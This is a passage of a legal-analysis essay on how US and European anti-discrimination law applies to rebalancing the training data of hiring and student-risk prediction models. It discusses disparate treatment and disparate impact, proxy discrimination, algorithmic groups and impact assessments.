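Suppose a county government uses the first of the two hiring models described earlier, which advances 59 of 100 white applicants and 41 of 100 Black applicants. The county rebalances the training data to narrow the racial gap and gets the second model, which advances 51 and 49. White people make up 50% of the applicants and 51% of those who advance under the second model.

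If the Supreme Court answers yes, white applicants will have no constitutional claim, even if the county wrote in emails that it wanted fewer of them to advance. The parents object that a government could then set a racial target, hit it exactly and use the balanced result as its defence. Somin (2026) argues in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that the rule would permit many kinds of unconstitutional discrimination against Asian Americans and other minorities. His wife was one of the parents' lawyers in *Coalition for TJ*.

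If the Court answers no, at least eight white applicants who would have advanced under the first model could point to their own loss, and a judge would have to examine why the county changed the model. These applicants would be much easier to identify than the children in the school cases, because an expert can run both models on the same applicants and list everyone whose result changed. Nobody can say for certain which children would have got into TJ under the old rules, since many never took the old tests. A "no" could therefore expose public bodies that use software to more claims than bodies that rely on human judgement.

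The Court could also reject the comparison with the applicant pool but still require proof of some harmful effect, as the school board says all four appeals courts already do. It would then have to choose a baseline for the new results. The parents use the results under the old policy, which assumes that the old policy was a fair starting point. That assumption is doubtful for a model, because if the first version wrongly rejected Black applicants, some of the white applicants who lose their places under the new one had them only because of those mistakes.

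The ruling will directly affect governments. It will probably also affect private schools, universities and hospitals that receive federal money, because Title VI follows the constitutional standard. Private employers already cannot rely on the applicant-pool test. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that Title VII protects individuals, so a balanced overall result does not excuse a discriminatory test. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it ruled unanimously that members of majority groups need no more evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination.

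### The guidance on "unlawful proxies"

The Justice Department's July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal money treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an institution uses it with the intention of helping or harming a group. Cooley's *US DOJ Memo Clarifies DEI Compliance for Federal Funding Recipients* (2025) explains that a criterion is also an unlawful proxy if the institution "selected" it "because" it correlates with a protected trait. The department's examples include requiring job applicants to describe their "lived experience" in ways that in effect assess their ethnic background.

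This second test could be much broader than one based on intention. A hospital might recruit nurses from a mostly Hispanic district because it needs Spanish speakers. It does not intend to favour an ethnic group, but it chose the district partly because of who lives there. The White House's *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) repeats a shorter version of the rule that depends on intention alone, so the wider test may be the result of loose drafting.

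The reason for choosing a criterion matters more than its effect. Constangy's *DOJ provides guidance on DEI and unlawful discrimination* notes that the Justice Department forbids employers to select criteria such as socioeconomic status in order to prioritise people by race or sex, and infers that employers may use such criteria for other reasons. In a separate memo, the department allows federal agencies to favour first-generation professionals if the programme is genuinely neutral.

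The guidance does not bind courts, but the government can threaten to withdraw funding from those who ignore it. It is also hard to apply to behavioural balancing, because it concerns criteria for choosing people. A behavioural cluster that a developer uses only to copy training examples is not a criterion anyone has to meet. The department could reply that the finished model's weights are criteria, and that the developer set them indirectly by choosing which examples to copy.

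### The case against balancing

The "because of" test in *Feeney* protects a lender that merely knows about a disparity, but it works against a developer who rebalances the data to change one. Because the claim depends on purpose, the cluster need not be strongly linked to the group. The last-minute cluster in the invented course would pass the proxy tests, but a developer who chose it to help women would still have chosen it because of sex.

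Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of purpose, so courts usually infer it from the history of a decision, departures from normal procedure and what officials said. Developers often keep much better records. If a developer trains five versions of a model, measures the gap between women and men in each and keeps the version with the smallest gap, as Cock and colleagues did with their student models, the experiment log contains the reason for the choice. If the gap is between racial groups, the Office of Legal Counsel would call that choice intentional discrimination against whoever is "balanced down".

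Whenever the benefit is scarce, balancing makes someone worse off. In the version of the course in which the original model missed more women than men, it flagged 20 students and the balanced model flagged 50. If the college can tutor all 50, no student loses anything. If it has 20 places and draws lots among those flagged, each of the original 20 students' chance of a place falls from 100% to 40%. Sixteen of those 20 were going to fail, and ten of the 16 were men.

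### The case for balancing

Behavioural balancing scores everyone with the same finished model, whichever cluster they resemble, so nobody gets a benefit for belonging to a group. Montgomery County, however, applies different standards to children from richer and poorer schools when it makes decisions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, but copying a training example does neither.

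This argument helps but doesn't settle the matter. TJ also judged every applicant by the same rules, but the parents complained that the board had chosen those rules for their racial effect. A developer therefore also needs a good reason for balancing that has nothing to do with race or sex.

She will often have a race-neutral reason to balance by cluster. A model that overlooks people with unusual study habits is a bad model whoever they are, and she can try to fix it without thinking about demographics. The school board's brief cites a 2026 Supreme Court decision, *Mullin v. Doe*, that would help her. People challenging the end of a programme that protected Haitians from deportation pointed to openly hostile remarks about Haitians. The Court still thought they were unlikely to prove a racial motive, because the government had a "strong, race-neutral explanation".

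The explanation has to match the results. In the invented course, the balanced model found every failing student but made 22 errors, up from 16. The college could defend that, since the extra errors only led to unnecessary offers of help. A lender would find it much harder to defend a loss of accuracy like the one the balanced income model showed in Zhao and colleagues' test. A firm that accepted such a loss would seem to care more about closing the gap than about making accurate predictions.

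Correcting a model's mistakes is also different from setting a quota. A developer who equalises how often the model overlooks capable women and capable men isn't aiming for a particular number of women. The difference is clearest when the outcomes recorded in the data are reliable. If they are biased, a correction based on them may leave the bias in place. A developer who instead adjusts the outcomes to favour a group moves closer to a quota.

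### The debate on race-aware algorithms

Legal scholars debated a version of this question before *Students for Fair Admissions*, mostly about developers who use race directly during training. Fagan summarises their positions. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that developers should remove bias from their models and that some ways of doing so are not discrimination and so need no special justification. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), concludes that race-aware methods need the same justification as any other affirmative action. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), say that removing bias requires considering race, though this may conflict with affirmative action law.

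If Kim is right, a developer can correct a biased model as part of building a good one, without the affirmative action defence that Bent's view would require. This disagreement matters much more now because that defence is becoming harder to rely on. The Supreme Court decisions of 1979 and 1987 that allow some voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII still stand, but the EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on such plans and the present Court may not follow those decisions. Kim's view fits behavioural balancing particularly well, since balancing can work without using anyone's race. Ho and Xiang's objection applies only if the developer uses demographic records to choose the clusters or the version.

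Fagan would make intention matter less. He compares a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that 100 civilians will die, with one who sets out to kill 100 civilians. A lawmaker who wants to save lives asks whether a guided missile could destroy the factory and kill only 50. Similarly, his proxy-power test would favour a balanced model that predicted equally well with weaker proxies, whatever the developer intended.

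His proposal is attractive because it gives developers a reason to look for better models. But he accepts that courts need not examine the means if the goal is unlawful, so a plaintiff could still argue that the developer's real goal was racial balance. Someone also has to measure how strongly each model's variables correlate with race and pick the model with the weakest correlation, and a hostile court could treat that choice as evidence of a racial purpose.

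### Four developers

Suppose four developers all use behavioural balancing to build a hiring model.

| Developer | What she does with demographic records | Evidence that she meant to help a group | Risk of a disparate treatment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Never looks at them | None from the balancing itself | Low |
| Second | Measures gaps in the finished model, but makes no choices based on them | Shows knowledge, not purpose | Low |
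| Third | Compares several versions and keeps the one with the smallest gap | Her rule for choosing | Real |
| Fourth | Gives extra weight to clusters because they contain many women or Black people | Her choice of clusters | High |

The first developer faces little legal risk from a man or white applicant who loses out. But women or Black applicants could still bring a disparate impact claim against her, and she would not expect it.

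Auditing treats nobody differently, so the second developer is also fairly safe from a disparate treatment claim. If she finds a large gap and leaves the model alone, her findings may help someone who sues over disparate impact. If she changes the model to narrow the gap, she is doing what the third developer does. *Ricci* gives her some protection if she can show more than the gap, such as evidence that the model predicts job performance badly.

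The third developer faces the hardest legal question. An employer can lose a disparate impact case at the last step for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so it would be strange if Title VII also punished an employer for finding and adopting one. Under the case law so far, she should usually win if she chose between equally accurate versions of the model before anyone applied for a job. But US courts have not settled whether reweighting training data in this way is disparate treatment, and the Justice Department would probably say that it is. Her legal risk is highest if she works for a public body or a recipient of federal money, or if she replaces a model already in use. She could lower the risk by choosing the version that works best for its worst-served cluster, without looking at demographics, but she would then be much less able to tell whether it helps women or Black applicants.

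The fourth developer's clusters come close to the guidance's definition of an unlawful proxy, because she selects them for their correlation with a protected trait. She can still argue that no applicant's score depends directly on a cluster, and she may win if nobody can show that they lost a job because of the balancing. A public employer that balanced by cluster for women would face a less demanding constitutional test than one that did so for a racial group, but Title VII makes no such distinction.

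### Positive action in Europe

European law gives the third and fourth developers more room. The EU's equality directives let member states allow "positive action", meaning measures that prevent or make up for disadvantages linked to sex, race and other protected traits. The EU's Court of Justice has set limits in cases about women's careers. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that let the man be chosen if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could prefer a less qualified candidate, but in *Badeck*, the same year, it allowed German authorities to reserve at least half of certain training places for women.

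Behavioural balancing is milder than any of these schemes because it guarantees nobody a job or even a training place. The third developer would usually not need the positive action exception, because she treats no man less favourably for being a man. The AI Act's exception for correcting bias may also let her use data on ethnicity. The fourth developer, however, weights her clusters because of who is in them, which can be direct discrimination under *CHEZ*. If so, she would have to rely on positive action. The directives let member states decide whether to allow it, so her position would depend on national law.

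Britain's Equality Act allows employers to take proportionate steps to overcome a group's disadvantage, and to prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over one who is equally qualified. In 2019 a white man who had done well at interview won an employment tribunal claim against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 applicants as equally qualified and then used protected traits to choose between them. The tribunal did not believe that so many applicants were equally good. A developer who wanted to defend her choice of model as a tie-break would likewise need to show that the models were equally accurate.

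## Which assumptions of the doctrine fail for behavioural clusters?

The plaintiffs in the last section objected to balancing, but a woman whom an unbalanced model misses would object to the lack of it. Before balancing, the detector that Cock and colleagues tested on an algebra course missed 56% of the women who failed and 43% of the men who failed. US students would probably have no private disparate impact claim against a university, so suppose an employer uses the same course to train its staff and gives a tutor to everyone the detector flags. Title VII would then apply.

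### Suing over the algebra-course detector

The women would start by counting detection as the favourable outcome. The detector found 44% of the women who failed and 57% of the men who failed, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.44/0.57, or 0.77, just below the four-fifths threshold. Cock and colleagues did not calculate this ratio or the other legal figures below, which follow from the percentages they published.

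The ratio depends on very few people. If women and men failed at the same rate, about 28 women and 52 men failed, so the gap of 13 points is about 1.1 standard errors. If the detector had found one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83 and passed the four-fifths test. The paper also gives 58%, instead of 42%, as the share who failed. With that figure, the gap is 1.3 standard errors, still less than two.

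The women would do better at the later steps. The employer would have to show that the detector serves its purpose, and the detector was not very good. Given one student who failed and one who passed, it rated the failing student as the higher risk 63% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The women could also point to a less discriminatory alternative, because the version balanced by cluster almost closed the gap and was more accurate overall.

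So the claim fails at the first step simply because too few people took the course. With the same percentages, the gap would reach two standard errors in a course of about 620 people. If the employer had trained 2,000, the gap would be about 3.6 standard errors, and the women would have a serious case. They would then face six legal assumptions about how discrimination works.

| What the doctrine assumes | Effect when the assumption is false |
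|---|---|
| Someone chose an identifiable variable | Defeats most claims of intentional discrimination; complicates proof of disparate impact |
| The variable stands in for the group | Defeats some claims of proxy discrimination, but not disparate impact |
| Discrimination happens when someone makes the decision | Complicates proof of who lost out |
| Removing the variable ends the harm | Changes the remedy, not liability |
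| Selection rates reveal the harm | Complicates proof, and defeats the claim if a court accepts no other measure |
| The people harmed belong to a group the law names | Defeats liability |

### A variable that nobody chose

In most proxy cases, somebody picked a criterion and a judge could ask why. The sheriff in *Dart* chose to consider neighbourhood, and Eastleigh chose the state pension age. With k-means, the algorithm sets the boundaries between clusters.

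The boundary can also move whenever the developer repeats the clustering. In the earlier example of six students, the centres of the two clusters were at 10% and 80% of work left to the last two days. A new student who left 50% would be nearer to the second centre and so count as a last-minute worker. If the late workers in the next year's class left 85%, 95% and 100%, their centre would be about 93%. If the other centre stayed at 10%, a student who left 50% would then count as a regular worker.

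A claim of intentional discrimination is weak if nobody chose the cluster for its link to sex. A disparate impact claim does not require such a choice, because the women can challenge the finished detector as a whole. Their difficulty is collecting enough cases. They may have to combine several years to reach 620 trainees, and the employer would reply that each year's retrained detector is a different practice, much as Workday argues that its features differ between customers.

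The women's best answer is that the employer followed one procedure throughout, with the same kinds of records and the same training program, just as an employer that changes the questions on its entrance test every year still has one testing policy. A judge would accept this more readily if each version of the model produced a similar gap, but the women can check that only if the employer has kept the old versions. Requiring employers to keep them would remove much of the difficulty.

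### Is the behaviour a proxy for sex, or sex for the behaviour?

Lawyers treat behaviour as a stand-in for the group, whereas Cock and colleagues treat sex as a noisy stand-in for behaviour. The direction makes no statistical difference, because the mutual information between sex and study habits is the same either way. It makes no difference to disparate impact either. Weerts and colleagues say that claims about effects have the advantage of avoiding difficult questions of causation.

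Those questions do matter for narrower ideas of proxy discrimination. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring model that favours applicants with a wide vocabulary. Suppose education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious. The model would reject religious applicants more often, but under Prince and Schwarcz's definition this would not be proxy discrimination, because vocabulary is useful for what it reveals about education.

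The algebra detector may have been similar. Women made up a substantially higher share of the cluster that worked steadily and on time than of the whole course, and only 21% of that cluster needed help. A detector that learned to treat steady work as a sign that a student didn't need help would miss many of the steady students who did, and so might miss more women than men. It would rely on steady work because steady students usually pass, whatever their sex.

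A European court could still ask whether a woman would have had those habits but for her sex. Weerts and colleagues note two objections to such questions. Nobody can change a person's sex and watch what happens, so no experiment can check the answer. Some philosophers also think it is a mistake to imagine changing a person's social category while leaving the rest of their life the same. Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, describes an under-appreciated puzzle about when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race.

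The problem may be that the law recognises only two categories of discrimination, direct and indirect. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third form. Recognising that form could matter where a statute covers only intentional or direct discrimination. The women suing over the detector do not need it, because indirect discrimination, which is judged by effects, is enough for their claim.

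### Tracing the effect to one person

The law lets people challenge an early stage of a selection process. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal*, Black employees working as provisional supervisors had to pass a written exam as the first step toward keeping the job. According to FindLaw's summary, 54% of Black candidates passed, about 68% of the pass rate for white candidates. Each of those employees had taken the exam and knew the result.

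The developer does the balancing beforehand with other people's records, so nobody on the algebra course goes through it. To find out whether a particular woman would have got a tutor, an expert has to train the detector once with the copied records and once without them, then compare her scores.

Comparing one balanced detector with one unbalanced detector would not settle whether balancing would have got the woman a tutor. The software randomly picks which records to copy, and a neural network like this one usually starts from random weights, so two detectors trained the same way can disagree about the same person. Suppose the expert trains each version 20 times, and 17 of the balanced detectors flag the woman but only five of the unbalanced ones do. Balancing would then probably have got her a tutor, but nobody could be certain.

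The women can prove a disparity without this evidence, since a disparity depends on totals for each group. They would need it later, when the court decides who gets a remedy, although US courts have sometimes divided back pay among a whole group when nobody could tell which members would have got the job. A man who claims he lost his tutor through balancing is in a weaker position, because he has to show from the start that he was one of the people it affected.

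### When removing the variable makes things worse

The usual response to a proxy is to delete it. In behavioural balancing, the cluster is not an input to the finished detector, so it cannot be deleted from it. A court could forbid the developer to use clusters in the balancing step, but according to the published figures, the gap between women and men would then go back up from one point to 13.

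Deleting the behaviour itself is not an option either, because the detector had no other inputs.

A court would do better to order a result. It could require the employer to retrain the detector, by whatever method, until the gap on a new group of trainees falls below a stated limit. The SafeRent settlement came close to this with its condition of independent validation. But the order would have to cover more than one trait, because balancing the algebra data by sex alone widened the gap by country.

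### Being missed for help

The women's ratio of 0.77 covers only people who went on to fail. The employer would object that the adverse impact ratio normally compares selection rates for everyone in each group. The example below uses the real numbers of students, rounded to whole people, and invented numbers of false alarms.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, and the detector flagged them | 12 of 28 | 30 of 52 |
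| Passed, but the detector flagged them anyway | 12 of 39 | 14 of 72 |
| Everyone who got a tutor | 24 of 67 (36%) | 44 of 124 (35%) |

Women and men got tutors at almost the same rate, so a court that looked only at selection rates would find no disparity. But the detector missed 57% of the women who needed a tutor and 42% of the men who did. Half of the women who got a tutor would have passed without one.

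The women have a good reply from employment law. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court said statistics should compare the people holding the jobs with the qualified people available for those jobs. By analogy, the people "qualified" for a tutor are those who would otherwise fail. No court appears to have applied this comparison to errors of this kind, but doing so would not require a change in the statute.

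Choosing among measures is harder. Banks and colleagues expect the single "adverse impact" of the older cases to split into several measures. A court could compare how often a model selects members of each group, how often it makes each kind of mistake about them, or whether a given score means the same thing across groups. A model that satisfies one of these tests typically fails another, and they think the doctrine offers little guidance on which should take priority. With the algebra detector, for example, balancing almost closed the gap in misses but widened the gap in false alarms.

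The choice should depend on how the decision affects people. Misses should count for more when the detector is used to decide who gets a tutor, but false alarms would be the more serious mistake if the employer dismissed everyone the detector flagged.

Even the right measure becomes inaccurate once the employer acts on the predictions. Suppose tutoring helps half of the people the detector finds to pass. Six of the 12 women and 15 of the 30 men then look like false alarms in the records. The detector seems to have found only six of 22 failing women (27%) and 15 of 37 failing men (41%). The ratio appears to be 0.67, but the true ratio in these rounded numbers is 0.74. An expert can avoid the error by running the detector on records from before the tutoring began, if the employer still has them.

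### People who share only a habit

In the invented course with 100 students, the first model missed every last-minute student who failed. In the version where it missed women and men equally often, those students would have no claim, because no statute protects people who put off their work.

Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls people in this position an algorithmic group. Some of these groups are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others are based on mouse movements or patterns of clicks that have no ordinary name. If an algorithmic group overlaps enough with a protected one, Wachter treats it as a proxy, which existing law can handle. She identifies a gap in the law for groups without enough overlap. For example, insurers in the Netherlands have charged more to people whose address has certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as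 4A.

Wachter thinks judges are unlikely to fill this gap. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Chacón Navas* (2006) that sickness is not a protected ground in itself, and in *Kaltoft* (2014) that obesity is protected only where it amounts to a disability. In *Parris* (2016), a pension scheme would not pay a survivor's pension to a man's partner because the couple had not entered a civil partnership before he turned 60, although the law had not allowed them to do so by then. The court refused to combine age and sexual orientation into a new ground, so it would be unlikely to create one for video gamers.

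She also rejects the obvious arguments for adding these groups to the list. The groups have no shared history of oppression and often no social identity, and the software's users need not consider them inferior. It may even be impossible to say which group the software treats better.

Wachter reads anti-discrimination law as protecting people's ability to plan their lives and to get work, schooling and credit. Someone who wants to become a nurse can find out which qualifications she needs and study for them. She cannot prepare for a criterion that is secret or vague, changes with each retraining, depends on involuntary acts such as eye movements, or has no meaning outside the software. Wachter calls such criteria "artificially immutable" because people can't change them, just as they can't change their age. Publishing the criterion would not be enough, since an applicant who learns that software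 is tracking her eyes still can't control how they move.

The last-minute students fit this theory only partly, because they could start work earlier. In the real course, a student would have had more trouble leaving her cluster, because a cluster drawn from hundreds of measurements has no clear rule to follow and she could not know which side of a shifting boundary she was on.

The main objection is that the law cannot protect every group. Ten yes-or-no facts about each person create 1,024 possible groups, and in a course of 191 people many of the occupied groups will have only one member. Any model that misses somebody has missed every member of some group. If each such group could sue, every imperfect model would be discriminatory, and "discriminatory" would mean little more than "inaccurate".

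A second objection concerns the law's purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan holds that its overall purpose is to reduce gaps in advantage between social groups. Women and Black Americans have faced disadvantages in many parts of life for generations, whereas a cluster may last only until the model is next retrained. Banks and colleagues take algorithmic groups seriously but warn against obscuring the distinctive history of the groups the law already protects.

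Wachter can answer the first objection, because her theory tests the criterion and does not require a longer list of groups. She also leaves open whether a particular criterion is justified, so an airline could still test pilots' eyesight. But her theory goes a long way towards a general right to rational decisions, and she accepts that anti-discrimination law does not provide one. It also works better against a firm that uses a strange criterion than against one whose model has seen too few examples of somebody's habits. Requiring firms to justify their inferences about people, which she links to her earlier work on data protection, seems a better way to protect such groups.

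A more immediate warning for courts in her account is that sorting people into sufficiently mixed groups can hide harm to a protected group. An employer that reported its detector's mistakes only by behavioural cluster could hide a gap between women and men from others and from itself.

### Would impact assessments help?

Swisher proposes that firms complete a "classification impact assessment" before they use a model for important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and schooling. The firm would have to state what categories the model creates, how closely they correspond to protected groups, and what foreseeable consequences they have for those groups. These consequences include feedback effects. For example, a lender that labels a borrower high-risk may charge her more, which makes her more likely to default.

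The model for this is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects in advance. A firm would first disclose its training data, inputs, design and test results. A government agency or independent auditor would then analyse the system, after which the public could comment. Swisher would give the job to the agency responsible for each field, such as the EEOC for employment.

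Assessments would help most with proof. The women suing over the detector could see the employer's tests without having to win a dispute over privilege, and a record of each version would help them show that the detectors used over several years were a single practice. The first question also covers categories that the law does not name, so an assessor could notice that a model overlooks nearly everyone with a certain habit. Those people would still have no legal claim, but the finding might lead the firm to fix the model.

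An assessor could still miss behavioural clusters, because the finished detector only flags people or does not, and the clusters are used only in training. An assessor would reliably find them only if the firm also had to disclose how it weighted its training examples. A firm that never recorded anyone's sex could not answer the second question without estimates or a survey. The assessment would also go out of date whenever the firm retrained the model.

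Swisher would allow a limited trial when a firm cannot fully test a system before launch, but a trial on 191 people would leave an assessor as unsure as a judge whether the gap was real. The EEOC and HUD, the two agencies Swisher names to do this work, have also turned away from disparate impact, so for now the proposal depends on the states or on firms that volunteer.

To encourage firms to volunteer, Swisher suggests that a sufficient assessment could count in the firm's favour in a later lawsuit, or even serve as a defence. This would be risky if the assessor used his example ceiling of 0.1 bits. Among the people who failed the algebra course, knowing whether the detector found someone gives only about 0.01 bits of information about their sex. The employer would pass and could then use the result against the women, regardless of how many of them it had trained. A limit on the gap in misses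 would suit this detector better, because that gap measures the harm the women are complaining about.
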